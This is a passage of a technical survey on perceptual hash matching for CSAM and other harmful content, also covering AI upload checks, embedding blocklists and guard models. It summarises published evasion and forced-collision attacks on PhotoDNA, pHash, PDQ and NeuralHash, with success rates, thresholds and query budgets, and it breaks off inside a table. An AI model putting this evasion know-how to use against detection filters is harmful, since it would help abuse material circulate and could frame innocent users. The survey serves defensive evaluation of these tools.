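# Collision and evasion attacks on hash-based matching in AI content safeguards

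## How hash matching works and where AI services use it

Hash matching finds copies of known files. An online service computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each file a user uploads and compares it with a list of hashes of files that reviewers have already judged illegal or harmful. If the new hash is on the list, or close enough to an entry, the service can block the file, pass it to a human reviewer or report it. The service can do this without having the harmful files. This matters most for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which companies are generally not allowed to possess. Detecting CSAM remains the main use of the technique.

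The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit that receives reports of CSAM in the United States, began assembling hashes in the early 2000s. Its list had grown past five million hashes by the time Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, published its technical paper *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022). In *SoK*, a survey of content moderation under encryption, Scheffler and Mayer (2023) still count hash matching as a best practice for finding CSAM. Other lists cover terrorist content and intimate images shared without consent. In its *Statement* (2026) on intimate image abuse, published in May, Ofcom decided to recommend that certain services use hash matching for these intimate images as well.

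### Exact copies and lookalikes

Changing a single pixel of an image gives it an unrelated cryptographic hash. Different files share a cryptographic hash so rarely that a match can be treated as proof that two files are identical. But almost any change to a file, even an unintentional one, breaks the match. For example, an app that recompresses photographs before sending them changes the hash of every one.

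A perceptual hash function gives equal or nearby hashes to images that look alike, so a resized or recompressed copy can still match. It measures how similar two images look rather than whether they show the same thing. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may. Both false matches and missed matches are therefore inherent in the design.

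Some services use both perceptual and cryptographic hashes. StopNCII, a UK charity project, lets adults hash their own intimate images on their devices and submit only the hashes. It uses a perceptual hash for images and MD5, a cryptographic hash, for videos.

### From picture to match

Perceptual hashes differ in their mathematics but mostly follow the same steps. The software first normalises the image, usually by turning it grey and shrinking it to a small fixed size, which removes much of the detail that compression and resizing would change. It then extracts features, such as the brightness of each region or the strength of edges, and reduces them to a short code. Finally, it measures the distance between that code and each listed code, and counts a match if the distance is no greater than a set limit, called the match threshold.

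A toy hash function shrinks every photograph to a row of eight grey squares, then writes 1 for each square brighter than the row's average and 0 for each of the others. A listed photograph has brightness values of 200, 180, 60, 120, 190, 70, 50 and 210. The average is 135, so its code is 11001001. Someone reposts the photograph with a pale logo that lifts the fourth square from 120 to 160. The average rises to 140, the fourth bit flips, and the new code is 11011001. The Hamming distance between the two codes (the number of bits that differ) is 1, so the copy matches if the threshold is 2.

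In the same toy example, a threshold of two flips also allows false matches. Of the 256 possible eight-bit codes, 37 lie within two flips of any given code, so a code picked at random would match a given listed code about 14% of the time. A threshold of zero cuts that to 1 in 256 but misses the copy with the logo. Real hashes are much longer, which leaves more room between unrelated images, but each service still has to set its threshold according to whether it considers false matches or missed copies worse.

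An image $x$ matches if the list contains some hash $h$ with $d(H(x), h) \le \tau$, where $H$ is the hash function, $d$ the distance and $\tau$ the threshold. Because an image can match any hash on the list, the chance of a false match grows with the list's length. If two unrelated images match once in a trillion comparisons, checking images against a list of five million entries produces about one false match per 200,000 images, and a single account may hold tens of thousands of images. A false match rate therefore means little unless it is specified as per comparison, per image or per account.

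### Four hashes in use

**PhotoDNA** is the oldest of the four and the most widely used. Microsoft developed it in 2009 with Hany Farid, then at Dartmouth College. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) lists Gmail, Facebook, Reddit and Discord among the platforms that use it, and cites a European Commission count of more than 150 organisations. Interpol's image database uses it too. Microsoft has never published the algorithm, but *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) reconstructs a likely version from public descriptions. In this version, the algorithm shrinks the image to 26 by 26 grey pixels, covers it with 36 overlapping blocks, and records four numbers for each block that describe how brightness rises and falls across it.

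That gives 36 × 4 = 144 numbers, each between 0 and 255. Some sources describe PhotoDNA's output as 144 numbers and others as 1,152 bits. These are equivalent because each number takes eight bits to store, and 144 × 8 = 1,152.

The bit count of a PhotoDNA hash is not directly comparable with that of other hashes, because software usually compares PhotoDNA hashes by Euclidean distance (the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers) rather than by counting flipped bits. A change from 127 to 128 flips all eight bits of a value (01111111 becomes 10000000) but moves the value by only one step. The values are also far from evenly spread. Steinebach found a mean of about 64 across 160,000 photographs, where an even spread would give 127.5, so the hash carries less than 1,152 bits of information.

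**pHash** is an open-source function well known in digital forensics. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace it to a 2010 thesis by Christoph Zauner. It uses the discrete cosine transform, a standard tool in image compression, to represent a shrunken grey image as a sum of waves. It keeps the low-frequency waves, which carry the broad pattern of light and dark. The 64-bit output records whether each one's strength is above or below the average.

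**PDQ** is a descendant of pHash that Facebook, now Meta, released as open source in 2019. StopNCII uses it for images. It produces a 256-bit hash and a quality score that marks pictures too featureless to hash reliably. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), an early test of the function, gives an expected distance of 128 between random pairs and cites Facebook's guidance that a distance of 30 or less is a confident match. If the bits were independent coin flips, distances would cluster around 128 with a standard deviation of 8, and 30 would be about twelve standard deviations away. But photographs share skies, faces and framing, so the real false match rate has to be measured.

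Apple's **NeuralHash** uses a neural network instead of hand-made features. According to *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022), the network turns an image into 128 numbers, and NeuralHash then multiplies these by a fixed matrix and rounds the result to 96 bits. Apple's design required hashes to match exactly, in effect a distance threshold of zero, so the network had to provide all the tolerance for small edits.

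A hash list works only with the hash function that produced it. Ofcom knew of no way to convert a list from one function to another. To switch functions, the list's keeper would have to hash the original files again, and may no longer have them or be allowed to keep them. This probably helps explain why a design from 2009 is still so widely used.

### Apple's 2021 proposal

Hash matching normally runs on a company's servers, but a server cannot read end-to-end encrypted files, so it cannot match them. Client-side scanning moves the matching to the user's device, before a message is encrypted or a file is uploaded. In 2021 two groups, one academic and one at Apple, independently proposed cryptographic protocols for doing this.

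Apple published its plan in August 2021 in *Expanded Protections for Children*. A phone would compute the NeuralHash of each photo being uploaded to iCloud Photos, compare it with an encrypted list of CSAM hashes stored on the phone, and attach the result to the upload as an encrypted "safety voucher". The phone could not determine whether a photo had matched. Apple's servers could open only the vouchers for matching images, and only after an account had passed a set number of matches. Apple's staff would then review low-resolution copies of those images and, if they confirmed the matches, disable the account and report it to NCMEC.

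In a security review from the same month, Apple (2021) expected to set that number at 30. Apple called it the "match threshold", but it is a count of images in an account and is unrelated to the distance between two hashes. Apple had found 3 wrong matches among 100 million ordinary photographs. It assumed a rate about 33 times higher, one image in a million, and chose the number of matches so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would stay below one in a trillion. To guard against a government adding other material to the list, Apple would accept only hashes supplied by at least two child safety organisations under different governments.

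With one error per million images, an account with a million photographs would have one wrong match on average. If errors were independent, its chance of reaching the threshold of 30 matches would be under one in $10^{32}$. But errors may not be independent, because one person's photographs tend to resemble each other and an attacker could deliberately send someone thirty doctored images. Researchers dispute Apple's accuracy claims and similar claims for PhotoDNA.

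Public criticism centred on privacy and on what else such a system might search for. Fortune (2021) reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned of "broader abuses". KSL NewsRadio's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos* (2022) reported that Apple postponed the launch in September 2021 and dropped the plan in December 2022. Apple has since faced the opposite complaint, in a lawsuit that sought to hold it responsible for CSAM allegedly circulating on iCloud. A judge dismissed the suit in July 2026 and said that protecting children was a matter for lawmakers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026). Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel extracted NeuralHash from an iPhone running a later version of the operating system, and report that it is still on all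 Apple devices for a purpose that Apple has not disclosed.

### How matching fails, and who pays

Evasion means altering a listed item so that it still looks the same to a person but no longer matches. It harms the people in the pictures, whose abuse keeps circulating, and deprives investigators of leads. People can also prevent a match without meaning to evade detection, for instance by cropping a photograph before posting it.

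A wrong match can be a natural collision, in which two different images match without anyone altering them for that purpose, or a forced collision, in which someone alters an unrelated image to match a listed one. Either can put an innocent user under suspicion of a very serious crime. With a forced collision, the attacker can also choose the victim by sending that person the altered image, which looks harmless. Wrong matches also add to human reviewers' work, and on a large platform even a low error rate can overwhelm them with false alarms.

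Forced collisions can also come from entries in the hash list. Ofcom describes the possibility that someone alters an image that belongs on a list before it is submitted, so that its hash matches an innocent picture. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because a list of CSAM hashes is nearly impossible to audit without the images the hashes were made from.

Steinebach's distinction between robustness and security explains much of the disagreement about these tools. He defines robustness as the ability to survive expected processing, such as compression and scaling, and security as the ability to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat the method. Designers of perceptual hashes have mostly aimed at robustness, so an attacker can still defeat a hash that works well on recompressed photographs. Such attacks have succeeded in the laboratory, including those by Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues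 on NeuralHash.

The difficulty of an attack depends partly on what the attacker can see. An attacker with white-box access knows the inner workings of the hash or filter, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs. PDQ's code is public, so everyone has white-box access to it. Researchers have extracted NeuralHash from Apple's operating systems, which include it. PhotoDNA's mathematics remain unpublished, but anyone with the leaked software can compute an image's hash, which amounts to black-box access with unlimited attempts.

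An attacker who has the hash function does not necessarily have the list of hashes used for matching. Under Apple's design, an attacker could have computed hashes on a phone without learning whether any of them matched. Matching on a server reveals even less, and the operator can monitor for probing, which is much harder when matching runs on a user's device. But keeping a hash function secret prevents public scrutiny, which Ofcom points out could reduce the function's accidental errors and make people more willing to accept it.

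### Where a list fits in an AI service

A developer can check items against a hash list at several points in an AI service, and the consequences of an error depend on where the check happens.

The most familiar use of hash matching in AI services is checking user uploads. A chatbot that accepts pictures can hash each one as a photo host does, before the model processes it. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that all Microsoft services use PhotoDNA to detect CSAM online, a description broad enough to include the company's AI products. A match on an upload concerns an identifiable user, so a false match can do serious damage.

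Hash matching works less well for generated images, because a list contains only what someone has already found. A newly generated picture will match only if it is very close to a listed image. Developers can also store the hash of each image their model generates, so that they can recognise it when it turns up elsewhere. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) suggested that companies explore these stored hashes, or fingerprints, together with signed metadata and watermarks, where the risk of abuse is high. But they judged that fingerprints alone cannot support high-confidence verification and become expensive at scale, and that a person should review each potential match.

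Developers can also use hash matching to filter training data. Database operators already hash their holdings to find duplicates, and a developer can check images against a CSAM hash list in much the same way before training begins. A false match does less harm here than in a system that reports people to the authorities. If the developer simply discards the innocent picture, the dataset loses one image out of millions and nobody is accused, so a looser matching threshold makes sense.

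Text prompts are awkward to match by hash because the same request can be worded in many ways. A blocklist (a stored list of items that a system refuses or flags) can hold words or phrases, or cryptographic hashes of them if the developer wants to keep the list unreadable. Such a list catches only exact phrases, perhaps after the system standardizes capitalization and spacing, so catching paraphrases requires some measure of meaning.

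### Embeddings and guard models

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent the content of an image or text. The network is trained so that similar items have embeddings that are close together. NeuralHash, for example, computes an embedding of 128 numbers before reducing it to bits. A filter can skip that reduction and compare embeddings directly. It embeds the prompt or image, measures the distance to each embedding on a blocklist, and refuses anything within a threshold. As with perceptual hashing, the choice of threshold trades missed items against wrong matches. However, embeddings can capture a much broader kind of similarity. Two differently worded requests for the same thing may have nearby embeddings, and so may a harmful question and an innocent one on the same subject.

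A guard model is a smaller classifier that checks the inputs or outputs of a larger AI model. Its developers train it on examples of acceptable and unacceptable content, and it then assigns each new item a category or a score. Because it doesn't rely on a list of known items, it can flag material that nobody has catalogued, which no hash list can do. But its verdicts are harder to check, because a classifier's score doesn't correspond to a particular original. With a hash match, a reviewer can compare the picture with the listed one and settle whether they are the same. The keeper of a hash list can also correct an error by deleting the bad entry, whereas the developer of a guard model has to retrain it or move its cut-off and then find out what else has changed.

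Apple's 2021 announcement included both a hash-matching system, NeuralHash, and a classifier in its Messages app that judged whether a picture sent to or from a child was sexually explicit. The classifier did not compare pictures with a list or report anything to Apple or the police. The app showed the child a warning and, for children under 13 whose parents had opted in, notified the parents if the child viewed or sent the picture anyway. Apple said NeuralHash was "not an ML classifier", since its task was to decide whether two images were the same. The milder response in Messages is consistent with advice from Scheffler and Mayer, who suggest that a system using machine learning instead of matching may call for a weaker response because confidence in the identification is lower.

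The difference between NeuralHash and a guard model is smaller for an attacker. Both pass their input through a neural network whose output shifts as the input changes, and both then apply a cut-off. An attacker who can observe those shifts can look for inputs that land on the wrong side of the cut-off, whether it separates listed pictures from unlisted ones or permitted requests from refused ones.

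## Laboratory attacks on image hashes

Researchers test how well a hash resists attack by altering ordinary photographs and counting how often the altered picture falls on the wrong side of the match threshold. Most use ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million labelled pictures. Published success rates range from 0% to 100%, sometimes for the same hash. Most of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers allowed the attacker to have and what they counted as success.

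When someone alters a picture $x$ into $x'$, the altered picture evades matching if $d(H(x'), H(x)) > \tau$ and forces a collision if $d(H(x'), h) \le \tau$, where $h$ is the listed hash of some other picture. Raising the threshold $\tau$ makes evasion harder but forced collisions easier, so no single setting protects against both.

In both cases $x'$ must still look like the original picture. Otherwise the task would be trivial, because a completely different photograph would evade any hash. Some studies exclude altered pictures whose visible change exceeds a fixed limit. Most set no limit, but steer the attack towards small changes and report how large the changes were.

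### Attackers with the full model

In *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (2020), Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer of Facebook attacked nine 256-bit hashes with complete knowledge of how each worked. Three were hand-built (pHash and two simpler relatives, aHash and dHash) and six used neural networks. The researchers took 1,000 random pairs of photographs and 1,000 pairs showing the same kind of object, and tried to alter one picture in each pair so that its hash exactly matched the other's. They succeeded in 94% to 100% of attempts, depending on the hash, and in 97% for pHash. Unaltered pictures almost never shared a hash, so chance cannot explain the result.

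An exact hash match is a demanding goal because it would count as a match under any threshold. The study did not measure evasion separately, but an exact match also achieves it, since a listed picture that takes on the hash of an unrelated photograph no longer has a hash close to its original one.

Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer set no limit on how much an image could visibly change. Their figures suggest larger changes than the "minuscule" ones they describe. For the seven hashes where they report structural similarity, a score that reaches 1 when two pictures are identical, the average was between 0.61 and 0.76.

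In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), Struppek and colleagues attacked NeuralHash, which Apple had planned to use. They extracted it from a Mac and hashed 20,580 photographs of dogs to stand in for a list of illegal images. They then altered 10,000 other photographs, trying to make each one match one of the dog hashes in all 96 bits, as Apple's design required, and succeeded with 90.8%. The average structural similarity between the original and altered photographs was 0.96. Most of the altered photographs had patches of colour, which were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice.

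Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer's attacker had to hit a fixed target. Struppek and colleagues gave theirs an advantage by aiming each photograph at whichever of the 20,580 hashes was already closest. Someone else would have the same freedom only if they wanted to trigger any match at all, rather than match a particular file.

Evasion was easier still, because changing one bit of the hash was enough to break an exact match. The main attack did this for all 10,000 photographs, and the altered versions had an average similarity of 0.9999 to the originals. Two restricted attacks, which could alter only a small part of each picture, succeeded on 99.95% and 98.2% of the photographs.

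A system with a looser threshold would still match an image after one bit of its hash flipped, so the team repeated the main attack, requiring more bits to change. The attack succeeded every time, even when more than half of the bits had to change, and the average similarity was still 0.96. No usable threshold could match these altered images to the originals, because the hashes of unrelated photographs also differ in about half of their bits.

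The same study measured how ordinary photo edits, which require no access to the hash, affect NeuralHash, using all 1.28 million pictures in ImageNet's training set. Moderate compression changed about 2% of the bits on average, or about two of the 96, which is enough to cause a miss when hashes must match exactly. Several other everyday edits changed far more.

### Attackers with a copy they can run

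An attacker who has the full model can calculate how each pixel affects the hash. One who can run the software but not see inside it has to find this out by trial, computing the hash a great many times. Each computation takes little computing power, though, and leaves no trace on anyone else's system.

In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, the largest test of this kind, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) attacked five hashes, including pHash and PDQ, in ten runs of 1,000 photographs each. They tested only evasion and assumed that the attacker knew the match threshold and could compute as many hashes as needed. The thresholds ranged from 6 to 14 bits out of 64 for pHash and from 70 to 90 out of 256 for PDQ. The attacks succeeded on every photograph for every hash and threshold, with one exception under aHash. Repeated attacks on the same photograph could produce quite different hashes,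 so adding known altered copies to the list would probably catch few new ones.

The near-perfect rate says little by itself, because the attack kept allowing larger changes until it worked. The size of those changes is more informative. Jain and colleagues measured the typical change per pixel as

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x'_i - x_i)^2\right)^{1/2}$$

where $n$ is the number of pixel values and each value lies between 0 and 1. A result of 0.10 corresponds to a shift of about 25 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. At the highest thresholds, a change of 0.10 or less was enough for 83.5% of photographs under pHash and 73.4% under PDQ. The authors call changes of this size imperceptible, though they also observe that PDQ seemed to require the most visible ones.

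Jain and colleagues also worked out how much change evasion requires in principle for hashes such as pHash and PDQ, before the final rounding to bits. The unrounded hash is a linear function $A$ of the shrunken grey picture, and it never increases distances, so $\lVert A\delta \rVert \le \lVert \delta \rVert$ for any change $\delta$. To move this hash by a threshold distance $T$, an attacker must therefore change the shrunken picture by at least $T$. They proved that a change of exactly $T$ can suffice, provided that it keeps every pixel within the permitted range. The change needed thus grows only in proportion to the threshold, with no point at which evasion suddenly becomes impractical.

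A smaller study shows how much an attack's success depends on how far the altered picture's hash must move from the original's. In *It's Not What It Looks Like*, Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021) studied reverse image search, where a user submits a picture to find out where else it appears. They built a search tool that returned any picture whose pHash differed from the submitted picture's in no more than 20% of its bits, then altered photographs to see whether the tool could still find the originals.

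When the target was to change 15% of the bits, the tool found every original because the altered pictures were still within the threshold. When the target was 31%, it missed the originals of all the ImageNet photographs and of 94% of a set of 50 faces. Blockhash, a more robust hash related to pHash, was tested with a threshold of 14% and missed every original at both settings.

Hao and colleagues measured visible change with LPIPS, a score that uses a neural network to approximate how different two pictures look to people. Identical pictures score 0, and the researchers consider pictures that score around 0.1 still visually similar. Their successful pHash attacks averaged 0.03 to 0.05.

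In *Squint Hard Enough* (2023), Prokos, Fendley and colleagues tested PhotoDNA and forced collisions, which neither of the studies above did. They used the leaked PhotoDNA software and Facebook's published code for PDQ. To choose thresholds, they measured the distances between the hashes of 157 unrelated photographs and picked values just below the smallest distance. The thresholds were 90 bits for PDQ and 1,800 for PhotoDNA, where they measured distance by adding up the differences across the hash's 144 numbers. They then took 30 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and tried to bring one picture's hash within the threshold of the other's.

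The attack succeeded on all 30 pairs for PDQ. The paper's success figures for PhotoDNA are inconsistent, with 17 of 30 in the main account and between 83% and 90% in a table comparing versions of the attack. Each PhotoDNA attempt took about four hours.

Prokos and colleagues judged PDQ somewhat more robust than PhotoDNA, although it looks weaker on these numbers. A threshold of 90 is three times the distance that Facebook describes as a confident match. They could make PDQ hashes match exactly, but the pictures became very noisy. In their PhotoDNA example, the altered picture was only slightly damaged, and its hash came within 342 of the target's, far below the threshold.

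The researchers give much less evidence on evasion. They altered a photograph of a boat until its PhotoDNA hash was 1,800 and then 4,000 away from the original's, and the photograph was still recognisable both times. The attack used only match-or-no-match results and took less than an hour. They report no success rate.

Prokos and colleagues also tried other known attack methods on the same 30 pairs. Against PhotoDNA, the methods' success rates ranged from 0% to 90%. An attack may therefore fail because of the method used rather than because the hash is robust.

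Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Atkscopes*, testing evasion and forced-collision attacks on pHash, PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash. They ran copies of the first three without using their inner workings and had the full NeuralHash model. They tested evasion on 50 photographs and forced collisions on 50 pairs, with thresholds based on the 157 photographs that Prokos and colleagues had used. The ranges below cover two versions of the attack, which differed in how they measured visible change.

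| Hash | Threshold | Evasion success | Visible change (LPIPS) | Forced collision success | Visible change (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pHash | 12 of 64 bits | 100% | 0.22–0.24 | 100% | 0.29–0.30 |
| PDQ | 92 of 256 bits | 100% | 0.45–0.49 | 100% | 0.42–0.46 |
| PhotoDNA | 3,855 | 100% | 0.21–0.23 | 100% | 0.43–0.48 |
| NeuralHash | 17 of 96 bits | 100% | 0.19 | 92–98% | 0.27–0.33 |

The sample is small, but fifty successes in fifty attempts would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 94%. The visible changes to the pictures are a bigger limitation. Every average in the table is above 0.1, the level Hao and colleagues considered visually similar, and the averages for PDQ are more than four times that level. Zhang and colleagues say their pictures kept their visual content, but acknowledge that they put success and speed ahead of picture quality.

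At the PhotoDNA threshold of 1,800, Zhang and colleagues forced collisions for every image pair, taking about half an hour per pair on an ordinary desktop processor. Prokos and colleagues had needed four hours and a graphics card, and their best version succeeded 90% of the time. But the faster attack changed the images more than twice as much, measured by total pixel distance.

Zhang and colleagues counted a forced NeuralHash collision when the hashes came within 17 bits of each other, and the average distance they reached was 13. Apple's design required an exact match, so a result at that distance would not have counted. Struppek and colleagues produced exact matches in 90.8% of cases, which is stronger evidence against NeuralHash although their success rate was lower.

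The two papers' PhotoDNA thresholds differ, and neither paper explains why. Prokos and colleagues report that the closest two of the 157 photographs were 1,809 apart, whereas Zhang and colleagues report 3,855 for what should be the same photographs, software and distance measure. Using the higher figure as the threshold makes a forced collision easier and evasion harder. The thresholds that services use for PhotoDNA are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer to practice.

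### Attackers with only a service's answers

An attacker without a copy of the hash can submit pictures to a service and observe how it responds, or attack a different hash and hope that the attack also works on the service. Hao and colleagues tried the second approach on four live search engines. They did not know how any of the engines matched pictures, so they altered photographs of faces using a hash on their own computer, submitted them to the engines, and checked the results by hand.

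The attack removed every relevant result from the first page on TinEye and Microsoft Bing for all of the photographs tested, and on Google for 64% of them. On Yandex, unrelated pictures made up 90% of the results.

*Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critical review of client-side scanning by Abelson, Anderson and other security researchers, took this study as evidence that evasion is possible even when the scanner runs on a server that the attacker cannot access. It also described attacks on perceptual hashes as highly transferable, meaning a change that defeats one algorithm will probably defeat many others.

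The first reading is plausible but an extrapolation. An attacker can see whether a change worked on a search engine because it shows users its ranked results, whereas a service that screens for CSAM may show the uploader nothing. Dropping off the first page of search results also differs from falling outside a match threshold.

In some of the available evidence, attacks on one image hash transfer only partly to others. Hao and colleagues altered photographs to defeat pHash and then tested them on four other hashes. Their basic attack always succeeded on pHash, but it stopped the other hashes from matching the altered photographs to the originals in only 32% to 66% of cases. Versions designed to transfer succeeded in 64% to 90% of cases but changed the photographs more visibly.

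All of those hashes are hand-built and share some early steps. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer found that forced collisions often carried over between similar hashes, particularly between neural networks of the same family, but almost never between hand-built and neural hashes.

Prokos and colleagues also tried to get around the lack of access by training neural networks to imitate PhotoDNA and PDQ, then attacking the imitations. None of the resulting pictures matched their targets under the real hashes, because the networks imitated them poorly. A better imitation might work, but this result suggests that having a copy of the real hash helps an attacker a lot.

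### Limits on queries and visible change

*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) reached a very different conclusion, that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash are notably robust. It argued that earlier researchers had given attackers too much freedom, and that a black-box attack with no limits may always succeed eventually.

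Their own attacker could see the hash of any submitted picture but not how the software computed it. The attacker had at most 5,000 queries for each of 100 ImageNet photographs and could change a picture by less than 0.1 per pixel, on the same measure that Jain and colleagues used. Evasion counted only if at least 30% of the hash's bits changed, and a forced collision only if the altered picture's hash differed from the target's in no more than 10% of its bits.

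Under these rules, no attempt to force a collision succeeded against any of the three hashes. The most successful of six evasion methods worked on 1% of photographs for PDQ, 28% for NeuralHash and 92% for PhotoDNA. The paper's general verdict of robustness therefore does not fit the PhotoDNA result, and its appendix names only PDQ and NeuralHash as hashes that could be considered robust to evasion.

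The authors also report what happens when evasion requires a smaller or larger change to the hash. These are the rates for the best attack method in each case:

| Share of bits that must change | PhotoDNA | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 100% | 10% | 77% |
| 30% | 92% | 1% | 28% |
| 40% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Which row applies depends on the service's matching threshold. Apple's rule for NeuralHash required an exact match, so an attacker would have needed a smaller change to the hash than even the top row requires, and the success rate there is 99%. Facebook's guideline of 30 bits for PDQ is about 12% of the hash, which puts the evasion rate somewhere between 10% and 64%. The 1% rate applies only to a service that tolerates much larger differences between hashes and so accepts more false matches.

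None of the rows translates neatly for PhotoDNA, because services usually compare its hashes without counting bits.

The distance a hash must move does not fully explain how often attacks succeed, however. Jain and colleagues had to change 35% of the hash's bits, yet they evaded PDQ with 73.4% of photographs while staying within a change of 0.10 per pixel. Madden and colleagues succeeded with only 1% of photographs, although they had to change fewer bits (30%). The most obvious difference is the number of queries. Madden and colleagues calculate that Jain and colleagues' attack allowed up to eight million per photograph, 1,600 times their own limit. Most photographs needed only a few percent of that, which is still hundreds of thousands of queries. The attack methods also differed, and the comparison by Prokos and colleagues shows that the choice of method can matter a great deal.

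For forced collisions, the limits on queries and distortion seem to account for most of the disagreement. Prokos and colleagues allowed PDQ hashes to differ in up to 35% of their bits, a much easier target than 10%, but Madden and colleagues' success rate for PDQ was zero even with a 40% target. They estimate that the earlier attack used 600,000 queries for PDQ and two million for PhotoDNA, and that it typically changed pictures by 0.42 per pixel for PDQ and 0.19 for PhotoDNA. Pictures altered that much would have exceeded their distortion limit of 0.1, even if the hashes had matched.

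(They also credit Prokos and colleagues with a 90% evasion rate for PhotoDNA. The earlier paper reports no such rate, and 90% is its best result for forced collisions.)

Attacks on NeuralHash were much more effective with access to the full model. Struppek and colleagues had that access and changed more than half of the hash bits for every photograph. Madden and colleagues could only query the model, and with 5,000 queries they never changed as many as 40% of the bits within their distortion limit. Apple had updated NeuralHash between the two studies, which could explain some of the difference.

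Few real attackers would be in the position of the attacker in this study, who can see the hash for every query but can make only 5,000 queries. Madden and colleagues say that slow software restricted how many images and queries they could process, so the limit partly reflects their tools. Copies of all three hashes are in circulation, and someone who has one faces no query limit. Someone without a copy would have to probe a service, which would be unlikely to reveal the hash and might notice thousands of similar uploads.

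The studies agree more closely that attacks on PDQ require the most visible damage to the image. Jain, Zhang and Madden and their colleagues found this for evasion, and Prokos and colleagues found it for close forced collisions. This is an advantage for PDQ, even though its code is public and PhotoDNA's is not.

### What an attacker would still need

Each of these experiments relied on something that a real attacker might not have. For forced collisions, the most important is a hash that is on the list. Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker could collect illegal images and hash them, since some would probably be listed.

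Prokos and colleagues also consider the route that Ofcom describes, in which someone doctors an illegal image before it joins the list so that it matches an innocent picture. The attacker does not need to know what is on the list. They worry that someone with access to the resulting alerts could use this attack to find out who is sharing, for example, a political image. Doctoring the image is technically the same task as any other forced collision, so the laboratory success rates apply to it. But no one in these studies tried to get a doctored image past the people who maintain a real list.

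Most of the studies counted an evasion attempt as successful when the altered picture no longer matched its own original, but a real list has many other entries that the picture could match by accident. Zhang and colleagues tested for such matches with lists of 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 photographs. Very few altered pictures matched another entry when the thresholds were strict, but accidental matches became more common as the lists grew. NCMEC's list is at least a hundred times longer than the longest of these, so with a loose threshold, some pictures that evaded detection in the laboratory would probably be flagged in practice because they matched another entry.

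How much an attacker can visibly alter an image also depends on the goal. People who exchange illegal images may accept a noisy copy as long as they can recognise it. An image used to incriminate someone through a forced collision has to look harmless enough for the victim to keep or forward it. A strict limit on visible change, like the one Madden and colleagues set, is therefore more reasonable for forced collisions than for evasion. Most of these studies measured visible change with formulas, which cannot determine what a particular recipient would notice or tolerate.

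Apple's requirement of 30 matches per account would have made framing someone take more work. But an attacker with a copy of NeuralHash can check each altered picture before sending it. At the 90.8% success rate that Struppek and colleagues achieved, 30 usable pictures would take about 33 attempts.

These experiments do not measure how often people attack hashes in practice. The researchers chose the photographs and attacked all of them, so a success rate of 100% shows only that an attack works when someone tries it, which may be very rare. Service records can fill only part of this gap. A forced collision produces a match that a reviewer may examine and find odd, but successful evasion produces no match for the service to count.

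## False matches and missed copies among unaltered images

Hash matching also produces errors on unaltered photographs. Even very rare errors will occur when a service checks billions of ordinary uploads. Companies and officials have quoted tiny error rates, most often "1 in 50 billion" for PhotoDNA and "one in one trillion" for Apple's NeuralHash system. In 2026, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, two cryptographers at KU Leuven in Belgium, reported rates that look millions of times higher. Much of the gap arises because the figures measure different things.

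### The birthday bound

In a group of 23 people, it is slightly more likely than not that two share a birthday, even though a year has 365 days. This is because 23 people form 253 pairs, and any of those pairs could match.

The same arithmetic applies to hashes. A set of $N$ images contains $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. If a hash has $n$ bits and each bit behaves like an independent, fair coin flip, two unrelated images share a hash with probability $2^{-n}$. The expected number of colliding pairs is therefore

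$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}\cdot 2^{-n} \approx \frac{N^2}{2^{n+1}}$$

This number stays negligible until $N$ approaches $2^{n/2}$, known as the birthday bound. NeuralHash has 96 bits, so its bound would be $2^{48}$, or about 281 trillion images. In a set of 200,000 images, the chance of a collision would be less than one in a billion billion.

A matching service compares each upload with each entry on a list, so the birthday bound, which assumes that every image in a set is compared with every other, does not apply. With an ideal 96-bit hash and a list of five million entries, a service would produce on average one false match per about $10^{22}$ uploads.

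### NeuralHash on celebrity faces

To see how far real hashes fall short of this ideal, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. They chose faces because CSAM often includes them and people keep many photographs of them on their phones. For comparison, they hashed the same number of photographs without people. They also made four blurred versions of the face collection, since people who share CSAM may blur faces to hide the perpetrators.

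When two images had the same NeuralHash, the researchers judged whether a person would see them as the same picture. They counted doubtful cases as copies, which favoured NeuralHash. They had also identified 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates in CelebA, and checked how many of these NeuralHash matched.

| Image set | False collisions | Images hashed before the first | Copies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
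| No people | 0 | none found | not reported |
| Faces, unblurred | 12 | 70,000 | 66% |
| Faces, light blur | 12 | 38,000 | 67% |
| Blur on the face only | 6 | 70,000 | 78% |
| Faces, medium blur | 126 | 6,200 | 60% |
| Faces, heavy blur | 270 | 3,100 | 50% |

(The last column is calculated from the paper's counts. The paper prints slightly lower percentages, such as 64.7% for unblurred faces.)

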